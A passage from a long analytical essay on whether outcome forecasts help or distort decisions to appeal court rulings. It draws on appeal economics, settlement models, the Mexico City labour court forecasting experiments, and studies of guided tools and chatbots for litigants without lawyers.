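Other appellants gain from the appeal whatever its result, because they keep the disputed money until it ends. If the delay is worth D, the threshold falls to

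(C + L − D) / (B + L)

With C = 500 and L = 1,000, a delay worth 1,000 lowers the threshold from 13.6% to 4.5%. If the delay is worth more than 1,500, the appellant gains financially even if the appeal has no chance of succeeding.

Brazil's national social security institute, the country's most frequent litigant, may be in this position. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino report that the Attorney General's office, which represents federal bodies, has around 7,000 specialised lawyers, and that the government can easily delay citizens' claims, usually through endless appeals. Because these lawyers are salaried, one more appeal adds little to the institute's costs, and taxpayers bear the expenses when it loses. The researchers do not estimate how much the institute gains by waiting, which would depend partly on the interest it owes on late payments. If the gain is large enough, a more accurate forecast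 will not reduce the institute's appeals.

### If everyone obeyed the forecast

In the previous section's example of 1,000 possible appeals, the tool forecast success for 215 people and failure for 785. If everyone followed the forecast, the court would hear only the 215 appeals, and the success rate would rise from 21% to about 50%. The court would avoid 682 appeals that were going to fail, but it would also never hear 103 of the 210 that would have succeeded.

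De Menezes-Neto and Clementino expect better forecasts to lead to better decisions about appealing and a smaller share of affirmed rulings. In the example, that share falls greatly, but appeals also correct only about half as many rulings. The success rate is a poor measure of quality on its own, because a court could reach 100% by deterring everyone except a few people whose cases were certain to succeed.

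The appellants themselves gain little. With the costs in the first row of the table, the 682 people who would have lost save 1,500 each, or 1,023,000 in total, and the 103 who would have won give up 9,500 each, or 978,500 in total. The group is better off by 44,500, about 57 per person. Where each side pays its own lawyer, dropping the appeal would be a mistake for the average person in this group, whose 13.1% chance of winning is above the 5% threshold. Showing people their individual probabilities would help, because some of the 785 have much better prospects than others.

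Some litigants are also likely to follow forecasts more often than others. Suppose that benefit claimants and the social security institute each bring 500 of the 1,000 appeals, with the same mix of forecasts, and that only the claimants follow them. The court would then hear roughly 608 appeals. The claimants' share would fall from half to under a fifth, so most appeals would come from the institute, which has a reason to delay. The overall success rate would rise only to about 26%.

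### Appeals as a way of finding errors

Whether the public should want the 785 appeals to disappear depends on what appeals are for. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell argued that they are a cheap way to find mistakes. The losing side often has information about whether the judge made an error. If losing parties decide which rulings to challenge, the higher court can concentrate on the cases where an error is most likely, which may cost less than making every trial more careful.

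In an example in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2009), Shavell assumed that an appeal costs both sides and the court $100,000 in total, and that a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. A full appeal is then worthwhile if the chance of reversal is above 40%. Shavell also considered a preliminary review, in which the court spends $20,000 to find out whether the chance is 10% or 90%. On these figures, cases with a chance below about 23% should end without any review, those between 23% and 69% should go to preliminary review, and the rest should go straight to a full appeal. Shavell proposed letting appellants choose between the two routes. He expected some people who now bring full appeals to choose the cheaper review, and some who now don't appeal because of the expense to start doing so.

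A forecast resembles this preliminary review and costs almost nothing, but it is much less informative. In the Brazilian example, an appellant has about a 50% chance of success after a favourable forecast and a 13% chance after an unfavourable one. Shavell assumed that the court's estimate would be better than the appellant's because judges are experts predicting their own behaviour, an advantage that software lacks.

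By Shavell's figures, the 785 appeals should still not go ahead. The court would have to hear about 7.6 of them to find one that succeeds, at a cost of about $762,000 for a benefit of $250,000. The appeals should go ahead if correcting one error is worth more than the cost of 7.6 appeals. That is quite plausible in a court where appeals are short and routine and a wrong ruling can deprive a disabled person of an income. People who disagree about whether forecasts improve the quality of appeals may be disagreeing about how much correcting an error is worth relative to the cost of an appeal.

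Shavell points out that appellants do not bear the full costs to the court and the other side, which leads to too many appeals. They also gain nothing when a new legal rule helps other people, which can lead to too few. He reached a similarly mixed conclusion about lawsuits in *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit in a Costly Legal System*. A forecast can correct appellants' estimates of their chance of winning, but it does not remove either distortion.

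Shavell's error-correction argument is weakest where it depends on what losing parties know. People without lawyers may know that a result is unjust without knowing whether the judge made a legal error. Forecasts could weaken the argument further if litigants rely on them instead of what they know about their own case. The Brazilian models use only the first ruling. A claimant may know that the judge overlooked a medical report, but a ruling that ignores a report can look the same as one in a case with no report. If the claimant gives up because of a low score, the appeal court never receives the information that could have exposed the error. It would be more sensible for the claimant to start with the score and adjust it upward because of the overlooked report.

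Edward Schwartz criticised a different assumption in Shavell's theory. As Shavell explains in his *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1996), the theory has appeal judges decide purely on what happened at trial, drawing no conclusion from the fact that someone appealed. If judges took an appeal as evidence of an error, people with weak cases would have more reason to appeal, and the decision to appeal might no longer separate strong cases from weak ones. Widespread forecasts might encourage this inference, since judges could suppose that anyone who appealed had seen a favourable forecast.

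### What unlikely and unsuccessful appeals contribute

In his 2009 calculations, Shavell assigns no social value to an affirmed ruling, because the result stays the same. This is hard to accept for appeals on unsettled points of law. The supplier in the first section appealed over a contract clause whose wording no appeal court in that jurisdiction had interpreted. If the court affirms, the supplier has wasted its money, but every other business with the same clause learns what it means. Shavell notes that resolving conflicts between lower courts can benefit society without benefiting the litigants, who still have to pay for the appeal.

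An unlikely appeal can also succeed and change the law. Suppose that each challenge to an outdated rule has an independent 5% chance of overturning it. Twenty challenges together have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. But if each challenger needs a 13.6% chance of success to make an appeal worthwhile, all twenty should follow an accurate forecast and not appeal, and the rule will survive. In practice the chances are not independent, because each defeat tends to strengthen the rule, so 64% is probably too high, but the individual's interest still conflicts with everyone else's.

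*AI and the law* (Thompson, 2024) describes an older theory by Paul Rubin and George Priest that relies on repeated challenges of this kind. Rules that impose needless costs give people more reason to go to court. Courts therefore review these rules more often and are more likely to overturn them eventually, even if judges decide at random. Thompson expects generative AI to speed up this process in accident law by making litigation cheaper. Forecasts could slow it down if they lead challengers to believe they will lose.

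The possibility of an appeal can be useful even when nobody brings one. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell argued that judges make better first decisions because they know that the loser can appeal. If judges anticipate which rulings people would challenge and avoid making them, the public gets this benefit while spending little on appeals. If litigants always followed forecasts, the threat of appeal would weaken. In the example of 1,000 appeals, nearly half of the rulings that deserved reversal had an unfavourable forecast, so a judge who made errors of that kind would have little reason to fear an appeal.

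One side's threat of appeal may also be stronger than the other's. Hübert (2019) used a formal model in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* to show that a trial judge with no personal bias may still favour the party with more resources if the judge is averse enough to being reversed. Forecasts could create a similar imbalance in benefit cases. A judge could expect the social security institute to appeal if it lost, while a claimant with a low score might not.

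### Why better forecasts could leave mostly close cases

The respondent, who won the first case, may see a forecast as well as the appellant, and the two sides can settle. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) is the best-known account of which disputes settle and which go to trial. It covers trials, but parties can also settle before or during an appeal.

Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), explain the model in detail. It places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of the standard and loses every case on the other, but neither party knows exactly where its own case lies. Each makes an estimate with some random error. Trial follows when

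P₁ − P₂ > (T − S) / J

Here P₁ and P₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, T is the combined cost of a trial, S is the combined cost of settling, and J is the sum at stake. The parties go to trial if P₁ minus P₂, multiplied by J, is greater than the money they would save by settling, T minus S.

The same disagreement about the facts matters much more in a close case. If the plaintiff places the case exactly on the legal standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation (the typical size of the error) below, their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning are 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If they instead place it two and three standard deviations below, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, a gap of only about 2 points. Clear cases therefore tend to settle, leaving mostly close ones for trial, where each side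 wins about half. As both sides' predictions become more accurate, the number of trials approaches zero and the plaintiff's success rate approaches 50%.

For appeals, this implies that an accurate forecast seen by both sides would remove strong cases as well as weak ones, because a respondent who expected to lose would offer a settlement. The success rate would move towards 50% as the forecasts improved. The rate also reached about 50% when all 1,000 people followed the tool's forecasts, but only because the tool was imprecise. With a perfect tool and no settlements, it would have been 100%. A 50% success rate could therefore result from either excellent or mediocre forecasts.

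The reversal rates given earlier for the Brazilian courts and the US regional federal courts of appeals are far from 50%. Priest and Klein's 50% prediction assumes that both sides have equal stakes and that they settle whenever a settlement would benefit both. These assumptions look especially doubtful in benefit appeals. A claimant may care about one pension, while the institute cares about thousands of similar claims, and de Menezes-Neto and Clementino say that Brazilian law discourages negotiated solutions. Klerman and Lee add that about two-thirds of American civil cases settle, while in other countries the share is often 20% or lower, which is too low for the 50% prediction to be a useful guide.

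Priest and Klein's more basic claim, that the cases courts decide are not a random sample of disputes, has much better support. Klerman and Lee cite a study of medical malpractice claims in which experts reviewed both settled and tried cases. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not.

Later models drop the assumption that both sides are equally well informed. If only the defendant knows how strong a case is, defendants with weak defences settle and those with strong defences go to court. The better-informed side therefore wins more of the cases that courts decide. A forecast that only an insurer or agency could see would probably have the same effect, and would make it appear to be in the right more often than it was.

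Lera and colleagues, who forecast the outcomes of American civil lawsuits, expect cases to settle earlier when both sides can consult a forecast. But in their data, which come from first-instance courts, forecasts helped least in the most uncertain cases, where disagreement is most likely to prevent a settlement. About a quarter of the documents in the most predictable group came from cases that settled, compared with more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and about a third in the most uncertain group. Lera and colleagues suggest that many defendants in clear cases never contest the claim, so there is no bargaining for a forecast to improve. Part of the pattern, however, results from how they measured uncertainty.

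### Weak claims that both sides know are weak

Weak claims can also persist when both sides agree on the odds. Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, showed that a claim can be profitable even when everyone knows it would fail. In their example, a plaintiff can file a lawsuit for $25 and has a 1% chance of winning $1,000 at trial. The trial would cost the plaintiff another $100 for an expected gain of $10, so the plaintiff would never take the case to trial.

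The defendant knows all this, but ignoring the claim means losing $1,000 by default, and fighting it costs $200 even though the plaintiff will then withdraw. If the plaintiff demands $180, paying is the cheapest option. Such a claim is worth filing whenever filing costs the plaintiff less than defending costs the defendant, as long as the sum claimed is large enough.

An accurate forecast would make no difference here, because both sides already know that the chance is 1%. Under a loser-pays rule, the defendant could recover the $200 and would have no reason to settle. A defendant who faces many similar claims can also spread the cost of preparation across them. In Rosenberg and Shavell's example, 1,000 related claims share $20,000 of preparation and each needs $50 of separate work. Each claim therefore costs $70 to defend, and the most a plaintiff can extract falls to the same amount. The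 defendant might also fight a few claims at a loss to gain a reputation for toughness.

The argument applies less neatly to appeals because an appellant has to show an error, and an appeal court doesn't normally reverse a ruling merely because the respondent stays silent. Delay gives the appellant more leverage. The customer in the first section, who is short of cash, might still settle for half the sum even after both sides have seen a forecast that the appeal has a 2% chance of succeeding. Making the loser pay legal costs would not solve this unless the payment also covered the harm caused by the wait.

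Thompson applies the model to generative AI, but assumes that the defendant cannot tell strong claims from weak ones. AI makes both filing and defending cheaper, so Thompson concludes that the number of frivolous claims could rise or fall, depending on which cost falls faster. In Rosenberg and Shavell's example, the cost of filing can fall by at most $25. If AI cut the defendant's cost by more than $25, the plaintiff's profit would shrink, but the claim would still be worth filing as long as defending cost more than filing.

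Thompson also argues that frivolous claims will not affect how the law develops, because claimants always settle or withdraw before trial. This step is the least convincing for claims that are very weak but not hopeless. The plaintiff with a 1% chance withdraws only because a trial costs $100 and is worth $10. If software cut that cost to $5, the plaintiff would have reason to go to trial, and the defendant would be willing to pay up to $210 to settle, which is the cost of defence plus the expected loss. An unrepresented appellant who can produce each new filing for almost nothing is in much the same position.

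Forecasts may be more useful to defendants who, unlike the one in the original model, don't know how weak a claim is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *AI-Generated Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, warns them not to assume that a sophisticated-looking filing has merit or that a short, unpolished one is frivolous. The firm recommends assessing the merits early and avoiding "reflexive nuisance-value settlements". A company facing hundreds of claims could use a well-calibrated tool to decide which ones to fight, and could gain a reputation for toughness by doing so.

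That reputation would also deter people with good claims. In another of Rosenberg and Shavell's examples, the plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning $300, but a trial would cost $250. The claim is worth only $210 on average, so this plaintiff would not go to trial either, and can get a settlement only because the defendant wants to avoid spending $200 on a defence. Like the plaintiff with a 1% chance, this one would have no reason to sue a company known for fighting every claim.

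## What litigants did when they were given forecasts

Studies have found that lawyers, students and litigants often overrate their own side of a dispute, which a forecast could correct. Researchers in Mexico City gave forecasts to people with ongoing employment claims and followed the cases for more than three years. The cases were at first instance, so the study provides indirect evidence about appeals.

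### How much people overrate their cases

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 lawyers across the United States for the minimum result they hoped to achieve in a case heading for trial and their estimated chance of achieving it. Lawyers who put that chance between 86% and 100% succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) reports that neither experience nor being asked to list reasons they might fail made the lawyers' predictions more accurate.

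Kiser, Asher and McShane studied the consequences of such misjudgments by comparing each side's last settlement position with the eventual verdict or award in 2,054 California cases from 2002 to 2005 in which settlement talks had failed. Errors were common. But both studies leave out disputes that settled early. If cases reach trial because the two sides disagree about the odds, as Priest and Klein's model assumes, optimists will be overrepresented among the litigants studied.

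Lawyers may also look biased simply because they choose clients whose cases they believe in. Experiments can rule this out by assigning sides at random. Spamann (2024) traces this research to Loewenstein and colleagues, who in 1993 had students play one party in a dispute. The students tended to overestimate the strength of the case they were given, and negotiations often broke down as a result. A 2019 replication supports the finding.

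*Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) surveyed both sides of ongoing cases in Mexico City. Workers gave themselves a 79% chance of winning on average, and the employers' lawyers gave their side 68%. These add up to 147%, so at least one side was far too optimistic. A statistical model estimated the workers' chance at 41%.

### The Mexico City experiments

Mexican employers owe most workers they dismiss at least 90 days' wages. When the experiments began, the Mexico City Labor Court received more than 35,000 claims a year and finished fewer than 30,000. Nearly all the claims came from workers who said that their employer had not paid what it owed. In more than half of the cases that workers won, they never collected any money.

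Sadka and colleagues built their forecasting tool, which they called a calculator, from 5,005 cases that workers filed in 2011 and that ended by December 2015. For the first phase, they used a smaller set from one division of the court. The model's inputs, such as wage, hours, length of service, type of lawyer and the payments demanded, all came from the worker's initial claim, so the model used no information from later in the case. About 30% of the cases filed in 2011 were still open in December 2015 and were therefore missing from the data. The research staff explained this selection effect to the parties.

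Each party who attended a hearing received a single sheet. One sample sheet was for a worker legally entitled to at least 44,110 pesos. It gave a 65.1% chance of a settlement, worth 26,052 pesos on average, a 3.4% chance of a judgment that the employer would pay, worth 50,925 pesos, and a 31.5% chance of getting nothing. The average across these outcomes was 18,699 pesos, or 42% of the legal minimum.

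A staff member spent about five minutes explaining the numbers. In the first phase, staff then offered to delay the hearing so the parties could negotiate with a court conciliator's help. In the second phase, the researchers gave each side a different sheet, though both included the expected settlement. Workers also saw how often people like them ended up with nothing, while employers saw how much workers collected on average when they won in court. The experiment therefore tested a forecast presented alongside the figure most likely to make each side settle.

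The researchers decided at random which cases, or which days' cases, would receive forecasts.

| Phase | Participants | Cases (with forecast) | Settled without a forecast | Change with a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2016) | Ongoing cases at any stage | 636 (315) | 6% on the day | +5 points |
| 2 (2016–17) | Cases at their first hearing | 1,096 (768) | 16% on the day | +4 points |
| 3 (2017–18) | Dismissed workers who had not yet sued | 1,929 (925) | 39% within two months | +6 points |

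Sadka and colleagues describe the first-phase result as a 75% increase in same-day settlements. The second-phase increase was similar in size but not quite statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level.

To test whether attention from research staff explained the forecast's effect, the researchers later gave some parties a leaflet about the court's conciliators instead of a forecast. The leaflet had no effect. A stronger comparison comes from the first phase, when staff gave a third group no forecast but asked them to sit down with a conciliator before the hearing. According to J-PAL's *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates*, this raised same-day settlements by about five percentage points, the same as the forecast. The leaflet result suggests that the content of the forecast mattered, but a short conversation with a neutral person seems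 to have worked just as well.

The forecasts also changed people's expectations less than the settlement figures might suggest. In the third phase, workers initially put their chance of winning at 89%. After seeing the forecast, they lowered it by six percentage points on average, and only 30% of them lowered it at all. Even with a forecast, most settlements were not close to the predicted amount. Of the cases that settled, 29% of those with a forecast did so within a quarter of that amount, compared with 24% of those without. The forecasts may have helped mainly by giving both sides a realistic starting point for bargaining.

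### Why it mattered who was in the room

The court did not require workers to attend most hearings, and they came to only 18% of the hearings in the first two phases, though their lawyers nearly always came. Sadka and colleagues combined the two phases and found that forecasts increased settlement only when the worker was present.

| Worker at the hearing | Settled on the day without a forecast | Change with a forecast | Settled within 42 months without a forecast | Change with a forecast |
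|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 11% | +2 points | 44% | −2 points |
| Present | 23% | +15 points | 50% | +9 points |

Settlements in cases where the client was absent did not increase over the following months, though they should have if lawyers had taken the sheet back to their clients. Sadka and colleagues conclude that the lawyers neither acted on the forecast themselves nor passed it on.

They also regard the effect on workers who attended as lasting, because the gap between the results for those workers and for absent workers changed little over 42 months. But the nine-point increase is less certain than the same-day result, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger for workers with private lawyers, who account for the whole effect. Only 132 cases involved a public lawyer, too few to rule out a moderate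 effect in those cases.

Private lawyers had reasons to keep quiet. They typically charged about 2,000 pesos (roughly $100) to file a claim and took 30% of anything the worker recovered. The filing fee made even a hopeless claim profitable for the lawyer, but about 40% of past claims filed by private lawyers had lost the worker money after fees. The percentage fee means lawyer and client both want a large payout, but they may still disagree about when to settle. A lawyer with thirty open cases can take a risk on each and wait years for the money, which is harder for someone with one case who has just lost a job and has bills to pay.

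Nobody recorded what the lawyers told their clients, so this is an inference. Some lawyers may have passed on the numbers badly, or clients may have distrusted them. Sadka and colleagues think lawyers could probably explain such a simple sheet.

Two findings count against another explanation, that workers came to hearings when their case was already close to settling. Among cases without a forecast, those in which the worker attended were not significantly more likely to have settled after 42 months. Workers also attended more often when the court happened to give them one of the earliest or latest hearing times, and using these random differences in timing to adjust for attendance barely changed the result.

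### Whether the workers gained

After 42 months, 48% of the cases with a forecast had settled, compared with 41% of those without one. The share that ended in a ruling giving the worker nothing was 20% with a forecast and 27% without. Sadka and colleagues infer that almost all the additional settlements came from cases the workers would otherwise have lost.

These raw figures probably overstate the effect, because the forecast group contained a larger share of second-phase cases, which settled more readily. In the table's adjusted estimates, the two-point fall among absent workers roughly cancels out the nine-point rise in the other cases, since workers were absent in more than four-fifths of cases. The inference about which cases settled is therefore less certain than the same-day results.

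To compare payouts, the researchers subtracted lawyers' fees and reduced the value of later payments by 50% a year, the rate at which the median worker in their survey discounted future money. They found no clear change in the average payout. On a measure that gives more weight to small sums, workers who attended did significantly better if they were given a forecast. Fewer of them received nothing, but fewer may also have received a large award. The typical worker probably gained, while a few with strong cases may have settled for too little. The comparison probably understates the benefit of settling, because it counts court awards in full and many employers never pay them.

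The third phase measured hardship more directly. Two months after seeing a forecast, workers were seven percentage points less likely than others to have stopped paying for a basic service such as electricity or water for lack of money. They were also seven points less likely to have gone short of money for food. They did not report being significantly happier.

Settlements also shortened the cases. When a worker with a private lawyer attended, the forecast shortened the case by almost four months on average. *Information and bargaining through agents* (2024), the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, presents this as the first experimental evidence from live court cases that better-informed parties resolve disputes sooner.

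### Forecasts before hiring a lawyer

Lawyers were apparently not passing on forecasts, so the researchers next approached workers who had not yet hired a lawyer. *Information and Lawyer Quality* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2019) describes an information booth on the court steps, where intermediaries competed to sign up newly dismissed workers for lawyers who paid a finder's fee. Of the workers who came to the booth, 44% were completely certain they would win if they sued.

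All the workers received basic information about their rights. On randomly chosen days, they also received a forecast, either alone or with a letter inviting the employer to meet a court conciliator. A forecast alone did not change how many workers sued, but it led them to hire better lawyers, mainly because fewer of them signed up through the intermediaries. Eight experienced labour lawyers assessed quality by rating the initial claims without knowing who had written them. Adding the letter also reduced the number of lawsuits.

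In *Accessing Higher Quality Justice*, a later account of the experiment, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2025) report that the information halved the market share of the worst lawyers, whom they call "ambulance chasers". The experiment's clearest effect was therefore on the choice of lawyer, which the forecast did not directly address. This suggests that a forecast can help people who go ahead with a case as well as those who drop it.

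The Mexican legislature drew on these experiments in its 2019 labour reform. Most workers must now attend a conciliation meeting before they can sue (Sadka and Molina, 2025, *Labour Justice Reform in Mexico*). They have to come in person and may bring someone they trust, but a lawyer cannot represent them at the meeting. Between 2019 and 2024, new lawsuits fell by 60%, from 237,067 to 95,096, and the share of disputes settled before any lawsuit rose from 72% to 83%.

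Sadka and Molina credit the new conciliation stage with preventing lawsuits. However, the number of these settlements also fell, by about 24%, so their share rose only because lawsuits fell faster. Some workers may have given up instead of settling, and the pandemic and economic changes could have affected the figures. Because the reform introduced compulsory meetings and neutral legal information together, its results cannot show the effect of forecasts alone.

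### Explanations and the intention to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked people about appealing, but did not give them forecasts. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes the experiment, in which 859 adults in the UK imagined losing a case where the court had used AI to help it decide. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third received no explanation.

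On a seven-point scale, people's intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation. All three averages were above the middle of the scale. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 when people received an explanation.

Whether this fall is good depends on why people became less willing to appeal. Under the previous section's decision rule, a lower estimate of the chance of success could be a good reason. But a general description of how an AI system works, which contains nothing about errors in a particular ruling, lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 points among people who learned the reasons for the recommendation in their own case.

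Some of that fall could still be reasonable, because someone who assumed that the AI's advice was close to random would have less reason to appeal after learning that the system was sound. But in the study, feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a court can explain a bad system just as respectfully as a good one. If people decide not to appeal because they feel respected, explanations could discourage those with good grounds as much as those with none.

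Researchers could test this by giving participants some rulings with a clear mistake and some without. If explanations improve understanding, they should reduce appeals against the correct rulings much more than appeals against the mistaken ones. If both kinds of appeal fell equally, that would suggest misplaced trust. The press release mentions no such comparison.

Other experiments also suggest that people judge AI decisions partly on grounds unrelated to accuracy. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but that the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. In an online experiment with 929 people about AI systems that allocate resources, Pfeuffer and colleagues found that a favourable result was the strongest predictor of whether people trusted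 the system and thought it fair. A person who has just lost in court may similarly dismiss a low forecast because it is unwelcome, or accept a high one too readily.

All three studies measured reactions to invented situations. Sargeant (2026), reviewing the British evidence in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, found no study of how people fared after a real case had gone through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system. Saying in a survey that you would appeal takes little effort, but a real appellant has to meet a deadline and may have to pay a fee. Many people who say they would appeal will therefore not do so, with or without an explanation.

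### How far the results extend to appeals

None of these experiments gave a forecast to people who were deciding whether to appeal a real ruling, and Sadka and colleagues mention no such experiment in their survey of earlier court studies. They cite a randomised study of unemployment insurance appeals in Massachusetts, but it tested whether lawyers helped claimants win, and found no effect.

Of these findings, the one about lawyers probably extends best to appeals. People who have lost a case often rely on the lawyer who ran it for advice on whether to appeal. A lawyer who charges for the appeal earns money even if it fails, and one who works for a share of the winnings may prefer to spend the time on another client. The first could have a reason to withhold a pessimistic forecast, and the second an optimistic one. A tool that only lawyers can see may therefore have little effect on their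 clients' decisions. People without lawyers do not have this problem, but they also have nobody to correct a misleading forecast.

The effect on settlement is much harder to apply to appeals. A Mexican worker who accepted a low forecast could usually settle a weak claim for some money. The respondent in an appeal has already won and may see no reason to pay anything, so an appellant with a low forecast may have to choose between continuing and giving up. In Mexico, workers dropped their claims or let them lapse in about 14% of cases, whether or not they were given a forecast. That is weak evidence about what people would do if they could not settle.

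Appeals also differ because some appellants gain from delay, as the previous section explained. In Mexico, delay mostly hurt the person who received the forecast, and an early settlement relieved that pressure.

It is also unclear how optimistic appellants are, because the studies of overconfidence cover people before a first decision. Hearing a judge reject their case may have made appellants more realistic, but those who still want to appeal may be the ones the ruling did not persuade.

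The circumstances in which people receive a forecast could matter as much as its content. In Mexico, trained staff at the court explained the sheet, often with the other side present and a conciliator nearby. Someone who asks a chatbot about an appeal as the deadline approaches has none of this. Sadka and colleagues add that even in the labour court, the benefits might shrink if everyone received forecasts, because a faster court could attract more claims.

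An experiment on appeals would be feasible in a court with many similar cases. The court could offer a random half of the losing parties a forecast, delivered directly to them, while they still had time to appeal. If a quarter of losing parties normally appealed, as in the Brazilian small claims data, about 1,100 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the appeal rate from 25% to 20%. That is only slightly larger than the third phase in Mexico. It would be harder to find out whether the appeals that the forecasts deterred would have failed. Independent judges would have to review a sample of the rulings that nobody appealed, because court records don't show how many of those appeals would have succeeded.

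## What forecasts do for people without a lawyer

People who appeal without a lawyer have to do the lawyer's work themselves, and a forecast of their chance of winning helps with only part of it. Suppose a mother loses a custody ruling and has 30 days to appeal.

| Her task | What it involves | How much a probability helps |
|---|---|---|
| Find an error | Working out what the judge got wrong in law, procedure or fact | Little, because she must name the error before a tool can assess it |
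| Judge its strength | Deciding whether an appeal court would agree and change the ruling | A great deal |
| Meet the deadline | Filing the right papers in the right court on time | Not at all |
| Write the brief | Turning the error into an argument, with references to the record and the law | Somewhat, if the tool rates each argument separately |
| Answer the other side | Responding to the points in the respondent's brief | Somewhat, if she can update the estimate after reading it |

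The tasks where a probability is no help can still end the appeal. Norton (2020), in *Mind the Gap*, warns that appeal procedure is difficult even for people with legal training. After a procedural mistake, the court may treat an argument as waived, meaning given up, or dismiss the appeal without considering its merits. An unrepresented person's chance of winning is therefore

P(win) = P(court reaches the merits) × P(win if it does)

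Suppose the mother's argument has a 30% chance on the merits, but there is only a 40% chance that her papers are good enough for the court to get that far. Her overall chance is 12%. A tool trained on appeals by people like her might give roughly that figure, which is below the 13.6% threshold in the earlier examples with modest costs, so she should give up. If a legal clinic checked her papers and raised the 40% to 90%, her overall chance would be 27% and the appeal would be worth bringing. She can't tell from the 12% alone whether her argument is poor, in which case she should drop the appeal, or decent but likely to lose through a mistake, in which case she should look for help with the paperwork.

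Past results can also reflect who the parties were. Lera and colleagues note that much of the work of American state courts is routine, low-value claims, often brought by large companies against people without lawyers. Some of these results may be predictable from the type of party and claim alone. A low estimate of a user's chances could then mainly reflect that people in their position usually lose, whatever their arguments.

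### Guided tools

The Duquesne University tool from the first section checks child support cases for errors that could be grounds for appeal. Norton, a member of Duquesne's law faculty, describes an application that helps people without lawyers write the documents that start an appeal in child custody cases.

Neither task requires a probability. For example, if a statute required judges to consider certain factors before deciding custody, a tool could check whether the judge had considered each one and flag any that were missing. Such fixed rules need no archive of past cases, and a lawyer can review them line by line. But somebody has to write them for each type of case and update them when the law changes. The rules also cannot rank arguable appeals, so an appeal with a 5% chance and one with a 50% chance could both pass.

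Norton illustrates the custody application with a case vignette, which shows what the application is for but does not measure how many users then file valid papers or win. A useful evaluation would compare how often courts dismiss appeals on procedural grounds when litigants use the tool and when they don't.

Developers can now build guided tools from general chatbots. *Judge AI* mentions a project that used a customisable version of ChatGPT to create two chatbots that advise people on low incomes in Arizona about state law, one for marijuana cases and one for evictions. The project concluded that such chatbots could be a useful alternative for people who could not otherwise afford legal help. Neither chatbot is aimed specifically at appeals.

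### Decisions that never reach the databases

A tool that estimates an unrepresented appellant's chances from past results needs records of how similar people fared. Many of those records are missing from the databases that developers are likely to use. McAlister compared the federal appeal courts' statistics for the first half of 2017 with the decisions available on Bloomberg Law, a commercial database. After removing a large reporting error at one court, McAlister found that more than 6,300 decisions on the merits were missing, over a third of the total. The appellant had no lawyer in 72% of the missing decisions, although unrepresented people bring only about half of all federal appeals.

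The missing decisions are public, but they are hard to find. Commercial databases mostly collect what the courts post free on their websites, and courts differ over which decisions they have to post. The rest are behind the federal docket system's paywall. For an earlier study, McAlister paid more than $80 for about 250 missing decisions from one court.

Decisions that do reach the databases often give prediction tools little to learn from. McAlister compared the length of decisions in routine appeals where the courts had affirmed without a hearing or a published opinion. These decisions averaged 666 words when the appellant had no lawyer and 1,084 when the appellant had one. In the Fourth Circuit the averages were 178 and 621 words, and in the Tenth they were 1,366 and 2,186. In the Eighth Circuit, decisions in prisoners' appeals averaged 99 words.

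Shorter decisions do not prove that judges neglected unrepresented people's appeals, because those appeals may be simpler on average, which McAlister could not measure. Whatever the reason for the brevity, a prediction model can learn from a 99-word decision that the appellant lost, but little about which arguments failed or why.

The gaps probably also make such a tool too optimistic. Leaving aside applications made directly to the appeal courts, judges reversed in 2.8% of the missing decisions, compared with 7.8% of federal appeals nationally. Using only the available decisions would therefore give a model too high a share of successes to train on. The training data would also lack some of the most useful examples, since 246 of the missing decisions went at least partly in the appellant's favour, counting partial reversals and cases sent back to the lower court.

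Developers could correct part of this problem with a database from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. It records how each appeal ended and whether the appellant had a lawyer, though not the text of the decision, so developers could check whether a tool's percentages match the results of unrepresented appellants as a group. But the Center warns that its data on unrepresented people may be unreliable. The Brazilian researchers probably had much less trouble with missing decisions because they worked from the courts' own electronic files. Commercial coverage may also have improved since 2017.

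### Chatbots as forecasters

Few people can find a guided tool for their kind of appeal, but almost anyone can ask a chatbot. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined how Reddit users describe their use of AI for legal problems. In 44.4% of the disputes, an ordinary person faced a company or other institution. Users reported a good result in 50.0% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 25.8% of those where the opponent had one. These are users' own accounts, and people may be more likely to post about a success, so the figures do not measure how well the chatbots worked.

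*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three chatbot models on American cases that had divided the judges, querying each model 10,000 times. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with the court's majority only slightly more than half the time, and Gemini 1.5 did worse. The test was deliberately hard, and all three models are now old. The models also agreed with each other more often than with the court, a finding that may prove more lasting. Someone who gets the same answer about an appeal from three chatbots therefore does not have three independent opinions.

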